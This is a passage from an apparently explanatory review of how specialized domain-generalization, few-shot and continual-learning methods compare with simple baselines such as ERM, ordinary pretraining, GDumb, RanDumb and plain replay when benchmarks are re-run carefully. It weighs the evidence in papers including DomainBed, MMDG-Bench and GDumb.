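Both averages understate the effects on ordinary images. They include the two digit datasets, which used a separate small network and no augmentation throughout, so their scores could not change. On the other five datasets, the larger network added about 5 points, roughly four times CORAL's lead over ERM on the same data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that an ImageNet-pretrained network's accuracy on new domains depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet, but two network sizes are too few to establish this.

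With ResNet-50, augmentation raised accuracy on the camera traps from 41.5 to 46.1 percent and on PACS from 83.2 to 85.5, but lowered it by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the other three datasets. The average gain may be small partly because pretraining had already included augmented images.

### Limits of the DomainBed result

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods DomainBed compares with ERM can behave almost exactly like it. Many of them minimize the ordinary loss plus a penalty multiplied by a weight λ, so they are nearly identical to ERM when λ is near zero. RSC has no such penalty but discards a share of the network's most active features during training, and its search range for that share starts at zero. When a method ties with ERM, average accuracy therefore can't show whether the method's idea doesn't help or the selection rule picked a version in which the idea was barely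 active.

They also say that a broad claim such as "this method does not beat ERM" cannot be proved, because it doesn't specify the datasets, networks and search. Their result holds for the setting they tested, and they allow that better implementations of some rivals might beat ERM. That setting includes a budget of 20 trials. Raising it to 100 for ERM on PACS gave 85.2 percent under pooled validation, no better than the 85.5 from 20 trials, although the oracle score rose from 86.7 to 88.0. This supports using the small budget for ERM under a usable selection rule, but is weaker support for using it for DANN, which has more hyperparameters to tune.

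Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether some of the datasets leave room for improvement. It isn't obvious that a network trained on photographs should be able to recognize cartoons, and anyone who needed to classify cartoons could label a few. If ERM is close to the best possible score, we can't learn much about a method from a tie with ERM. They suggest that the upper limit may be the accuracy after training on the test domain itself, but they did not measure it.

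### Later use of the protocol

DomainBed's procedure has since become the de facto standard, according to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026). The study also describes HAROOD, a benchmark modelled on DomainBed that tests activity recognition from sensor data. Results on HAROOD varied considerably with the network and the evaluation setting.

A comparison with DomainBed's baseline requires more than using its datasets. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for a new method on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. The pretrained network stayed frozen so that any difference would come from the training objective. With the network frozen, ERM averaged only 62.2 percent on PACS, compared with 85.5 in DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50. A gain of 2 points over the frozen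 baseline may reflect a useful objective, but the method still scores far below ordinary fine-tuning. When the study fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and tested it on the photographs in PACS, the new method scored 95.0 and ERM 95.1. This near-tie is weak evidence about how the methods compare, because photographs are the easiest PACS domain for a network pretrained on photographs.

### A re-run with video, sound and other signals

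*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models that combine several kinds of input. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialized methods on 95 transfers between domains, which required training 7,402 networks. Dong and colleagues had developed four of the eight specialized methods, so they had no obvious motive to understate the gains.

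The benchmark covers three kinds of task. The first is recognizing actions in video. EPIC-Kitchens contains actions filmed in three kitchens, and HAC shows humans, animals and cartoon characters performing the same seven actions. The second is identifying which of six conditions a motor is in, such as a bearing fault, from vibration and sound recordings made at four motor speeds. The third is judging whether a speaker's opinion is positive or negative. The training and test clips for this task come from different collections, some in English and some in Chinese.

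For each method and dataset, Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and 10 random combinations of settings, chose among them by pooled validation, and averaged the chosen configuration's results over three random seeds. The table gives accuracy on the test domain after training on all the other domains, except in the last column, where the model was trained directly on the test domain.

| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Lead over ERM | Trained on test domain |
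|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and audio) | 59.78 | 64.87 (MBCD) | 5.09 | 71.05 |
| Humans, animals, cartoons (video and audio) | 68.93 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 2.02 | 92.81 |
| Motor faults | 69.90 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 8.33 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 0.97 | 75.22 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment, where four of the eight specialized methods did worse than ERM, but not for motor faults or the kitchens. On the kitchens, the best method beat ERM by more than 5 points in three of the four tested combinations of video, audio and optical flow (a record of motion between frames), and by 4.3 in the fourth. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test scores inflates the lead, but if scores vary between seeds about as much as they do on HAC, luck would explain only a point or so.

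The advantage is also more consistent than the summary suggests. The benchmark has ten settings with several training domains, counting each combination of inputs separately, and three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten. MOOSA trains on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another. CMRF is designed to keep one input from dominating the others, and JAT is an adversarial method related to DANN. The ten settings share much of their data, so the results are not independent, but this pattern would still be unlikely if none of the methods were better than ERM.

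Other results support the sceptical reading. On HAC with video and audio, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.59 points for ERM and 1.26 for MOOSA, so a lead of 2 points could be partly noise, although MOOSA ranked above ERM with all three seeds. A more serious problem is that much of the original gain depended on the particular combination of method and network. When Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with transformers and re-ran five of the methods, the best lead on the kitchens dataset fell from 5.09 points to 0.69, and MOOSA dropped about a point below ERM on both video datasets. JAT still led by 1.5 points on HAC but was level with ERM on the kitchens dataset.

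Users also can't rely on a method's record from another task. MBCD, a distillation method, did best on the kitchen data with video and audio but came last on motor faults, slightly below ERM. On HAC, blurring the test videos moved SimMMDG, which separates what the inputs share from what is specific to each, from about 2 points ahead of ERM to about 2 points behind.

The baseline in this benchmark is less carefully tuned than DomainBed's. The published search ranges cover only settings specific to each specialized method, with none for ERM, and all the methods share one optimizer and batch size. The specialized methods had 11 configurations to choose from, while ERM apparently had nothing to vary. On this evidence, the limited search favours the specialized methods, although Dong and colleagues argue that it handicaps every method equally. Tuning ERM's learning rate and regularization might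 have reduced the leads of 5 and 8 points, but the size of any reduction is unknown without running the experiment. The seed averages also don't account for luck in the search, because only the final training run was repeated.

### The gap to training on the target domain

MMDG-Bench includes a model trained on the test domain, a comparison that DomainBed lacked. On motor faults, this model scored 99.87 percent, almost 22 points above the best method trained without such data. On HAC with video and audio, the gap was also about 22 points. The tasks are clearly solvable from the available signals, so a performance ceiling does not explain why the specialized methods tie with ERM.

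The best method closed about 45 percent of the gap between ERM and the target-trained model on the kitchens, 28 percent on motor faults, 10 percent on sentiment and 8 percent on HAC. The target-trained model is not a strict upper limit, however. On the kitchen with the fewest clips, it scored 60.2 percent, while MBCD scored 59.4 percent after training on the other two kitchens, which together have about four times as many clips.

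Adding training domains improved accuracy more than replacing ERM with a specialized method did. When Dong and colleagues trained ERM on two kitchens instead of one, its accuracy with video and audio rose by 8.5 points, compared with the 5.1 points gained by switching from ERM to MBCD. On HAC, a second domain added 7.4 points, while switching to the best method added 2.0. On motor faults, ERM rose from 42.6 percent with one training domain to 69.9 percent with three. Dong and colleagues conclude that one additional, different domain helps more than any specialized method they tested. In every case, however, the extra domains also brought extra examples, so the experiments can't separate the value of variety from the value of more data. The advice to collect data from another site first is sound either way.

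The largest version of CLIP that Dong and colleagues tried made an even larger difference on HAC. It scored 91.1 percent without any training on the dataset, about 20 points above the best specialized method and close to the target-trained model. CLIP was trained on a vast collection of web images that very probably included animals and cartoons, so HAC's test domains were hardly new to it. On the kitchens, the same model scored only 33.0 percent and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, scored 39.7, both well below ERM's 59.8. General pretraining had not replaced training on the task there, though newer models may do better.

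## Few-shot methods re-run against ordinary pretraining

Researchers began re-running few-shot methods in 2019, the year before DomainBed, and the results cast doubt on the basic premise of meta-learning, that training should imitate the test. The imitation is unnecessary if a network trained without practice tasks learns new classes just as well.

### The standard test and its plain rival

Mini-ImageNet, a common few-shot benchmark, has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small images each. It uses 64 base classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 novel classes for testing. To make a test task, the experimenter draws N novel classes at random, K labelled images of each, and some further images for the model to classify. N is usually 5, and K is 1 or 5. The reported score is the mean accuracy over many tasks.

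Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, averaged accuracy over 600 tasks and gave 95 percent confidence intervals, typically of about 0.7 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 points across tasks. These intervals account for random variation in which tasks were drawn but not in how the network was trained, so a one-point lead is weaker evidence than it seems.

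Meta-learning can be compared with a standard-training baseline, in which the experimenter trains an ordinary classifier on all the base classes, freezes its features, and fits a new classifier to the N × K labelled images of each test task. The new classifier can be linear, such as logistic regression, or use the nearest-mean rule of prototypical networks. With that rule, the baseline differs from prototypical networks only in how it trains the features.

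### Augmentation, network depth and a change of domain

Chen and colleagues re-implemented four meta-learning methods (MAML, prototypical networks, matching networks and relation networks) with the same optimizer, initial learning rate and augmentation. Matching networks compare a new image with each labelled image by cosine similarity, and relation networks learn how to make the comparison. Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary pretraining, both with a linear classifier (Baseline) and with a classifier based on cosine similarity (Baseline++).

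Earlier work had badly underestimated ordinary pretraining. With five labelled images per class on mini-ImageNet, its published accuracy was 51.0 percent, against 63.2 percent for MAML, but that baseline had been trained without data augmentation. In the re-run, ordinary pretraining with augmentation reached 62.5 percent and MAML reached 62.7 percent, which reduced MAML's lead from 12.2 points to 0.2.

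The table gives accuracy on five-class tasks. CUB is a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 4-layer network, 5 labels per class | Mini-ImageNet, ResNet-18, 5 labels | CUB, ResNet-18, 5 labels | CUB, ResNet-18, 1 label | Trained on mini-ImageNet, tested on CUB, ResNet-18, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Baseline++ | 66.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
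| Matching networks | 63.5 | 68.9 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 53.1 |
| Prototypical networks | 64.2 | 73.7 | 86.6 | 73.0 | 62.0 |
| Relation networks | 66.6 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 68.6 | 57.7 |
| MAML | 62.7 | 65.7 | 83.5 | 68.4 | 51.3 |

On CUB with five labeled examples per class, the best and worst methods differed by 15 percentage points in accuracy with a four-layer network, but by only 4 with ResNet-18. On mini-ImageNet, the deeper network instead changed the ranking, raising the two baselines by 9 to 12 points and MAML by 3.

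The baseline beat the meta-learning methods most clearly when the base classes were everyday objects and the new classes were birds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the baseline training a new classifier for each task, while most of the meta-learning methods adapt little or not at all. Matching networks improved considerably when they fitted a new output layer to the networks' features, and so did MAML when they gave it 100 gradient steps instead of a few. Some of the baseline's advantage therefore came from adapting at test time rather than from how it learned its features.

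A change of domain doesn't always favour the baseline. Chen and colleagues also trained on handwritten characters from non-Latin alphabets and tested on Latin letters and digits, with one labelled example of each. The meta-learning methods scored 70 to 76 percent and the baselines 64 to 65. No method used augmentation in this test, and Chen and colleagues think the baselines overfitted to the base classes as a result. On CUB with one labelled example per class, matching and prototypical networks beat the plain baseline by more than 7 points, even though the baseline had augmentation and a deep network.

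Applying the same training settings to every method also put prototypical networks at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues trained all the meta-learning methods on five-class tasks, but prototypical networks were originally trained on 20-class tasks when each class had five labelled examples. Returning to 20 classes raised the four-layer version from 64.2 to 66.7 percent on mini-ImageNet. The 0.6-point gap between Baseline and prototypical networks with ResNet-18 is too small to show which is better. Training on five-class tasks is also a disadvantage when the test has more classes, as it would for most of an ecologist's cameras. On 20-class tasks with ResNet-18, Baseline++ scored 50.9 percent, prototypical networks 45.0 and Baseline 42.0.

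### Frozen features and fine-tuning against published results

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) made a stronger claim for ordinary pretraining in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They fitted logistic regression to frozen features scaled to unit length and compared the result with published scores. The closest competitor was MetaOptNet, a meta-learning method that used the same ResNet-12 network with a support vector machine as its classifier.

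In *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on the few labelled images. They used a larger network and one set of hyperparameters for every benchmark. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy with one labelled image per class, then with five.

| Method | Mini-ImageNet | TieredImageNet | CIFAR-FS | FC100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
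| MetaOptNet | 62.6 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 81.6 | 72.6 / 84.3 | 41.1 / 55.5 |
| Frozen features (Tian) | 62.0 / 79.6 | 69.7 / 84.4 | 71.5 / 86.0 | 42.6 / 59.1 |
| Frozen features with self-distillation (Tian) | 64.8 / 82.1 | 71.5 / 86.0 | 73.9 / 86.9 | 44.6 / 60.9 |
| Fine-tuning (Dhillon) | 57.7 / 78.2 | 66.6 / 85.6 | 68.7 / 86.1 | 38.3 / 57.2 |
| Transductive fine-tuning (Dhillon) | 65.7 / 78.4 | 73.3 / 85.5 | 76.6 / 85.8 | 43.2 / 57.6 |

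Frozen features beat MetaOptNet, a much more complicated method, in six of the eight comparisons and trailed by about a point or less in the other two. Tian and colleagues' version with self-distillation won all eight. Self-distillation trains a second copy of the network to match the first copy's predicted probabilities as well as the labels. MetaOptNet did not have this step, so the

plain version is the fairer comparison.

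Tian and colleagues also offer evidence about why ordinary training works. When they gave a shared network a separate output layer for each classification problem, accuracy on mini-ImageNet with one labeled example per class fell from 62.0 to 58.5 percent. Learning to tell all the base classes apart at once seems to produce better features than solving many small problems.

The largest margin was on Meta-Dataset, a benchmark of ten image collections. Frozen features averaged 68.0 percent, compared with 60.9 percent for the best published results, which were chosen separately for each collection from seven methods and three networks. The published result was higher only on aircraft. However, the scores came from different training recipes, so the 7-point gap reflects the recipe as well as the absence of meta-learning.

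Dhillon and colleagues' results are more mixed than their headline claim of beating the state of the art. With one label per class, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than MetaOptNet on three of the four benchmarks. The winning version is transductive, meaning that it also trains the network to make confident predictions on the unlabelled test images. Most of the methods it was compared with did not use those images. An ecologist with many unlabelled photographs could reasonably use the transductive version, though it is much slower, taking 20.8 seconds per task compared with 0.07 for prototypical networks.

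### A defence of MAML

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, object that Tian and colleagues compared methods that used different networks, so the source of the gain can't be identified. Miranda's group trained MAML and an ordinary classifier to convergence on 21 benchmarks, using the same network and optimizer for both.

They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the difference in mean accuracy by the standard deviation across tasks. They treated a gap of less than one percentage point, usually a d of about 0.06, as no difference. They also scored each benchmark's diversity as the average distance between its tasks, comparing tasks by which weights of a fixed network matter for each.

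On the less diverse benchmarks, pretraining won 20 comparisons, MAML won 19 and one was a tie, with an average d of 0.09 in favour of pretraining. On the more diverse ones, MAML won 18, pretraining won 6 and 18 were ties, with an average d of 0.105 in favour of MAML. Miranda and colleagues call these effects small by the usual statistical standards. By their typical conversion, though, a d of 0.1 is between one and two percentage points, which is as large as many of the gains that few-shot papers report.

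The case for MAML on diverse data is weaker than it looks from the 18-to-6 count. Sixteen of the 42 comparisons use a single dataset with networks of different widths, and every trained MAML model counts twice, once with 5 gradient steps and once with 10. MAML's average lead of 0.105 also leaves out the ties. Including them lowers it to about 0.035, although two results on handwritten characters account for much of that drop.

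Diversity doesn't explain the results within the first group either. MAML did better every time on the three least diverse benchmarks, while pretraining did much better on the more diverse flower and texture datasets. The group's average effect is near zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out, with a d above 1 for pretraining on flowers and close to 1 for MAML on aircraft. Miranda and colleagues have shown that pretraining does not always beat MAML, but not which property of a dataset determines the better method.

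### Separating training from adaptation

Chen and colleagues' experiment with extra adaptation raised the question of how much training and adaptation each contribute. To answer it, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, combined many methods of training a network with several methods of adapting it to a new task. They tested the combinations on nine datasets from Meta-Dataset, using tasks with five classes and five labelled examples per class. The table shows some of the results.

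| Training method | Training data and network | Nearest mean | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | Mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 63.7 | 74.2 |
| Ordinary classifier | Mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 67.0 | 74.9 |
| FEAT | Mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 69.1 | 76.8 |
| IER | Mini-ImageNet, ResNet-12 | 69.3 | 77.5 |
| Prototypical networks | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| Ordinary classifier | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 84.9 |
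| CLIP | 400 million image–text pairs, vision transformer | 83.0 | 90.3 |

FEAT trains an ordinary pretrained network on practice tasks. It beat the ordinary classifier by about 2 points under both rules, so practice tasks can help when they come after pretraining. Meta-Baseline follows the same order but gained no more than 0.3 points. IER used no practice tasks and did at least as well as FEAT.

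These differences are small compared with the effect of better features. Training the ordinary classifier on ImageNet with a larger network raised its nearest-mean accuracy by 12 points, compared with less than 5 for prototypical networks. Luo and colleagues suspect that ordinary training benefits more from additional data because it has to separate all the classes at once, while a practice task involves only a few. They also found that adding training classes helped much more than adding images of the same classes. For an ecologist preparing for rare species, this suggests labelling photographs of more species before labelling more of the common ones.

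Training on more ImageNet classes eventually lowered accuracy on handwritten characters and medical images of skin. Prototypical networks trained directly on characters recognize new characters almost perfectly, so a small amount of relevant training data can help more than a large general collection.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the ranking of training methods does not depend on the adaptation method, which would remove the main reason for making training resemble the test. Their results contain exceptions, though. For example, FEAT on the small network beat ImageNet-trained prototypical networks by 1.7 points under the matching-network rule but lost to them by 1.6 points after full fine-tuning.

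Tian and colleagues had concluded that fine-tuning on a few images does harm, because frozen features scored 61.1 percent on mini-ImageNet with one label per class, while Dhillon and colleagues' fine-tuning had scored 57.7 with the same type of network. When Luo and colleagues tuned separate learning rates for the pretrained layers and the new output layer, with the second usually much larger, full fine-tuning did better on average than every other adaptation method, even with one label per class. Its advantage was small when the new images resembled the training data and labels were few, as on mini-ImageNet, and grew with more labels or less similar images. Researchers proposing partial fine-tuning methods had also used stronger networks for their own methods while copying the scores for full fine-tuning from an older benchmark.

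### Linear probes on vision-language models

Current few-shot work mostly starts from models such as CLIP, which can classify images without labelled examples. *A Survey of Low-shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation via Representer Theorem* (2024) compares this approach with a linear probe, the simple baseline. CLIP converts each class name into a list of numbers and uses it as that class's weights in a linear classifier. A linear probe keeps CLIP's image features but learns the weights from scratch, so it discards the information CLIP learned about the class names.

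The standard linear probe does not use the class names, which is a serious handicap with one image per class. Learned prompts, which replace the words around a class name with trained numbers, do use them, as do many adapters, which are small trainable modules added to the model. In *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024), the standard probe starts far behind LP++, a linear probe developed for CLIP, and catches up as labels increase. If a prompt or adapter beats only the standard probe, its advantage may come from the class names.

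Much of the accuracy in these comparisons comes from pretraining. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, CLIP averaged 57.7 percent accuracy over 11 datasets without labels, and Tip-Adapter, a leading adapter, averaged 65.3 percent with four labelled images per class. The gain from the labels ranged from less than half a point on one dataset to 29 points on another.

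Ordinary training can also do better than a linear probe. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with CLIP, logistic regression on frozen features scored 83.2 percent, 7 points below full fine-tuning. In *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024) used LoRA, a general technique that fine-tunes a network through small additions to its weight matrices. Using the same hyperparameters for all 11 datasets and every number of labels, they report substantial gains over prompt and adapter methods. Keeping the settings fixed rules out tuning on each dataset's extra labels, which had inflated earlier results, but the chosen settings may still happen to suit these 11 datasets.

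In 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues tested validation-free linear classifiers, which avoid the extra labels in another way. But all these experiments compare ways of adapting a pretrained model. They don't test whether adding practice tasks after pretraining at CLIP's scale would still bring the 2 points that FEAT gained on a small network.

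## Continual learning methods re-run against replay and retraining

Continual learning has two simple baselines, replay and retraining from scratch on all the data the learner has kept. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) compares a deliberately crude version of retraining with published methods in ten settings. This version, also called GDumb (Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner), has no mechanism to prevent forgetting. If it beats methods that have one, something is wrong with those methods or with the benchmarks.

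### How GDumb works

GDumb stores a fixed number of labelled images and discards the rest of the stream. Suppose the buffer has room for six images and a camera first sends only images of deer. The first six deer fill the buffer, and GDumb discards every later one. The first bobcat belongs to a new class, so GDumb stores it and deletes a random image from the largest class, deer. Each class's share is now 6/2 = 3 images, so the next two bobcats also replace deer, leaving three of each. The first coyote replaces an image from one of these two tied classes, picked at random. The share is now two, so a second coyote replaces an image from the class that still has three. The buffer then holds two images of each species, and GDumb discards any further deer, bobcats or coyotes.

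When someone needs predictions, GDumb trains a new network from random weights on the buffer alone. No weights carry over, so training on later tasks cannot overwrite weights that earlier tasks depend on. The drawback is that the network learns from only six images.

The sampler stops accepting images of a class once that class has filled its share of the buffer, so it can miss later changes in how the class looks. With a camera trap, for example, most of the stored deer would come from the start of the stream, and the buffer would hardly reflect a change of season. Most of the benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because they divide a fixed dataset into tasks by class, so each class looks the same throughout.

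### Where GDumb won and lost

The table compares GDumb with its best competitor in several of the settings. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In a one-pass setting, the learner sees each image once unless it stores the image. Scores are accuracy at the end of the sequence, except in the fourth row, where they are accuracy averaged over the whole sequence.

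| Setting | Images stored | GDumb | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes at a time, one pass | 200 | 35.0 | 29.8 (MIR) |
| Same | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 (MIR) |
| CIFAR-10, overlapping tasks of unequal size, one pass | 500 | 45.8 | 29.6 (GSS) |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes first, then one at a time, many passes | 1,000 to 2,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 (PODNet) |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, many passes | 2,000 | 24.1 | 46.9 (BiC) |
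| CIFAR-100, one pass, task known at test time | up to 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 (plain replay) |
| Tiny ImageNet, many passes, task known at test time | 4,500 | 45.5 | 56.0 (PackNet) |
| Same | 9,000 | 57.3 | 56.0 (PackNet) |

GDumb won clearly when the learner had one pass over the data and no information about the task. MIR, which replays the stored examples that the next update would damage most, trailed it by 12 points with 1,000 stored images. GDumb could lose when other methods made many passes over each task. BiC, which corrects a network's bias towards recent classes, reached nearly twice GDumb's final accuracy on the 20-task sequence. BiC could train on each task's images many times before discarding them, while GDumb trained only on the 2,000 it had stored.

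In their abstract, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania claim state-of-the-art accuracy in almost all their experiments, which overstates their results. They report that GDumb leads all ten competitors by at least 7 points on Tiny ImageNet with the larger buffer, but in their table PackNet is only 1.3 points behind and stores no images. They also say that GDumb narrowly beat PODNet on CIFAR-100. It beat one version by 0.4 points but lost to another by 3 points.

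GDumb's 58.4 percent average in that comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. GDumb ended the 20-task sequence at 24.1 percent, with about 20 stored images for each of 100 classes. The sequence behind the 58.4 percent average also allowed 20 images per class, but it begins with a network already trained on 50 classes, and GDumb probably started from this network instead of random weights. If so, its near-tie with PODNet is weak evidence of how well training on the buffer alone works.

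Unlike the tuned baselines discussed so far, GDumb used one set of training settings throughout. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tuned nothing, which makes its wins more impressive. But its training recipe differed from the competitors' in ways that may have helped. On everything except handwritten digits, GDumb used CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of one training image into another. On Tiny ImageNet, the competitors used dropout, weight decay or no regularization, and GDumb also used a different network from theirs. A full re-run would have given every method the same recipe.

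### The objection that GDumb ignores the stream

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a buffer of 1,000 keeps 2 percent of them. Discarding the rest is a wasteful way to build a product. *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) argues that GDumb is not a valid continual learning strategy at all, because the model never adapts to a new task and has to start from scratch each time.

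The objection that GDumb wastes data actually supports the comparison. MIR saw all 50,000 images and kept the same 1,000, yet did worse than a network trained on the 1,000 alone. Whatever MIR gained from the other 49,000 did not make up for what it lost by training in sequence. GDumb is a useful minimum standard because it doesn't train on the rest of the stream, so any method that uses those images well should beat it.

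Computing time is a better reason to object to GDumb, although a single round of training is fast. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report that GDumb trained in 60 seconds, even on a slower graphics card, compared with 105 for plain fine-tuning, 250 for EWC and 5,238 for GEM, which solves a small optimization problem at each step to avoid raising the loss on stored examples. However, each round produces only one usable network. If the ecologist wants an up-to-date classifier after each of 17 tasks, GDumb has to train 17 networks, although the early ones have smaller buffers to learn from. A method that updates its weights continuously always has a usable network.

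### Random features in place of learned ones

GDumb's wins leave open what the competitors had learned from the stream. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, tested this by replacing the network's learned features with random ones. Their method, RanDumb, stores no images and works as follows:

1. Before any data arrive, draw D random vectors ω₁, …, ω_D and never change them.
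2. Turn each image's pixels x into features φ(x), which are the values cos(ωᵢᵀx) and sin(ωᵢᵀx) for every i, divided by √D. The product φ(x)ᵀφ(y) is then close to exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), a measure of how similar two images are pixel by pixel.
3. Keep a running mean μ_c of the features for each class c, and one covariance matrix S for all classes.
4. Assign a new image to the class with the smallest (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

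The last step uses the nearest-mean rule of prototypical networks but multiplies by S⁻¹, which keeps a group of correlated features from being counted many times. The means and covariances do not depend on the order in which the images arrive, so learning from new images does not make the classifier forget earlier ones.

The table shows accuracy after a single pass through the data, with classes introduced one at a time. VAE-GC and PEC are specialized methods that store no images, and PEC was the best earlier method in this setting.

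| Method | Images stored | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 500 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| GDumb | 500 | 50.7 | 8.2 | not reported |
| VAE-GC | 0 | 42.7 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| PEC | 0 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 0 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| One network, all classes together, one pass | all | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

RanDumb beat every method on CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet and lost only to PEC on CIFAR-10. The last row helps explain this result, since even a network that received all the classes together reached just 33.0 percent on CIFAR-100, because one pass is too little training. Under these rules, perfect feature learning would have gained about 4 points over random features. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are too restrictive for studying how networks learn features, and recommend limiting computation instead of memory.

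The title claims more than the comparison can support, because RanDumb's classifier is also unusual. On CIFAR-100, removing the covariance correction lowered its accuracy from 28.6 to 12.0 percent, while replacing the random features with raw pixels lowered it only to 19.0 percent. Raw pixels with the corrected classifier therefore came within one percentage point of VAE-GC. Showing that the learned features are worse than random ones would require testing both with the same classifier.

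RanDumb also benefits from some tuning. For each dataset, the study set the regularization parameter λ to whichever value in its sensitivity test gave the best accuracy. With λ fixed at 0.0001 for every dataset, RanDumb would have scored 26.1 percent on CIFAR-100, slightly below PEC. Its leads of 2 to 3 points over PEC are therefore fragile, but its leads over plain replay are far too large to come from the choice of λ.

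Bigger buffers change the ranking again. With 1,000 stored images and two classes at a time, GDumb scored 61.2 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.5 for VR-MCL, the best of the newer methods in that comparison, and 55.6 for RanDumb. On Tiny ImageNet with the same number of stored images, VR-MCL scored 13.3 percent, RanDumb 11.6 and GDumb only 4.6, because 1,000 images is just five for each of the 200 classes.

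### Frozen pretrained networks

If a pretrained network is available, its features can replace the random ones. The network stays frozen, and the learner only updates the class means and the covariance matrix. Adding a class requires computing one more mean, and the old means stay valid because the features never change. A method that fine-tunes the network as tasks arrive should at least beat this baseline, since otherwise the fine-tuning has done more harm than good.

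Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on seven datasets with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Each sequence began with two classes and added one class at a time. In the table, SLCA keeps training the whole network, while RanPAC adapts it only at the start and adds a random projection. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

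| Method | CIFAR | ImageNet-R | Birds (CUB) | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLCA | 86.8 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 18.2 |
| RanPAC (improved code) | 89.4 | 69.4 | 89.6 | 57.3 |
| Frozen network, class means and covariance | 86.8 | 64.9 | 88.5 | 67.1 |
| Training on all classes together | 93.8 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 86.9 |

The frozen network matched or beat continued fine-tuning on all four datasets. RanPAC did 1 to 5 points better on three of them but 10 points worse on cars. Methods that freeze the network and learn prompts mostly collapsed.

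The collapse is weaker evidence against the prompt methods than it looks, because they ran with their original hyperparameters after Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues had changed the task sequence to one class at a time. They suspect that prompts learned on 20 or 50 classes carry over to later tasks, while prompts learned on two do not. The specialized methods were therefore the untuned side of this comparison, a position usually held by the baseline. The result still matters to an ecologist who adds species one by one, because searching for new settings takes labelled data and time, and the class-mean classifier needs little of either.

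Training on all classes together still beat the frozen network by about 20 points on ImageNet-R and on cars. Pretrained features don't contain everything these datasets require, so a method that could safely improve them could score much higher. On birds, the gap was only 2.6 points, so we can't learn much from a comparison there.

### Plain replay in language models

The same question applies to language models, because developers repeatedly fine-tune one model for new tasks. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) argue in *SuRe* that earlier work underestimated replay because it compared methods that use the boundaries between tasks with a version of replay that doesn't.

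Hazard and colleagues tested replay on two sequences of text datasets, one with four tasks and one with 15, using the language model T5 and keeping 2 percent of the data. In *MedCL-Bench*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the base version of T5 on ten biomedical tasks, such as answering questions about research abstracts and finding drug interactions, and kept five examples per task for replay. The first two columns show the final accuracy that Hazard and colleagues report, and the third shows an average over the eight task orders that Zeng and colleagues tried.

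| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks | 10 biomedical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 | 28.5 |
| EWC | 47.9 | 44.8 | 48.1 |
| O-LoRA | 75.4 | 68.8 | 42.1 |
| Plain replay | 76.9 | 69.1 | 60.3 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 80.0 | 76.3 | 76.1 |

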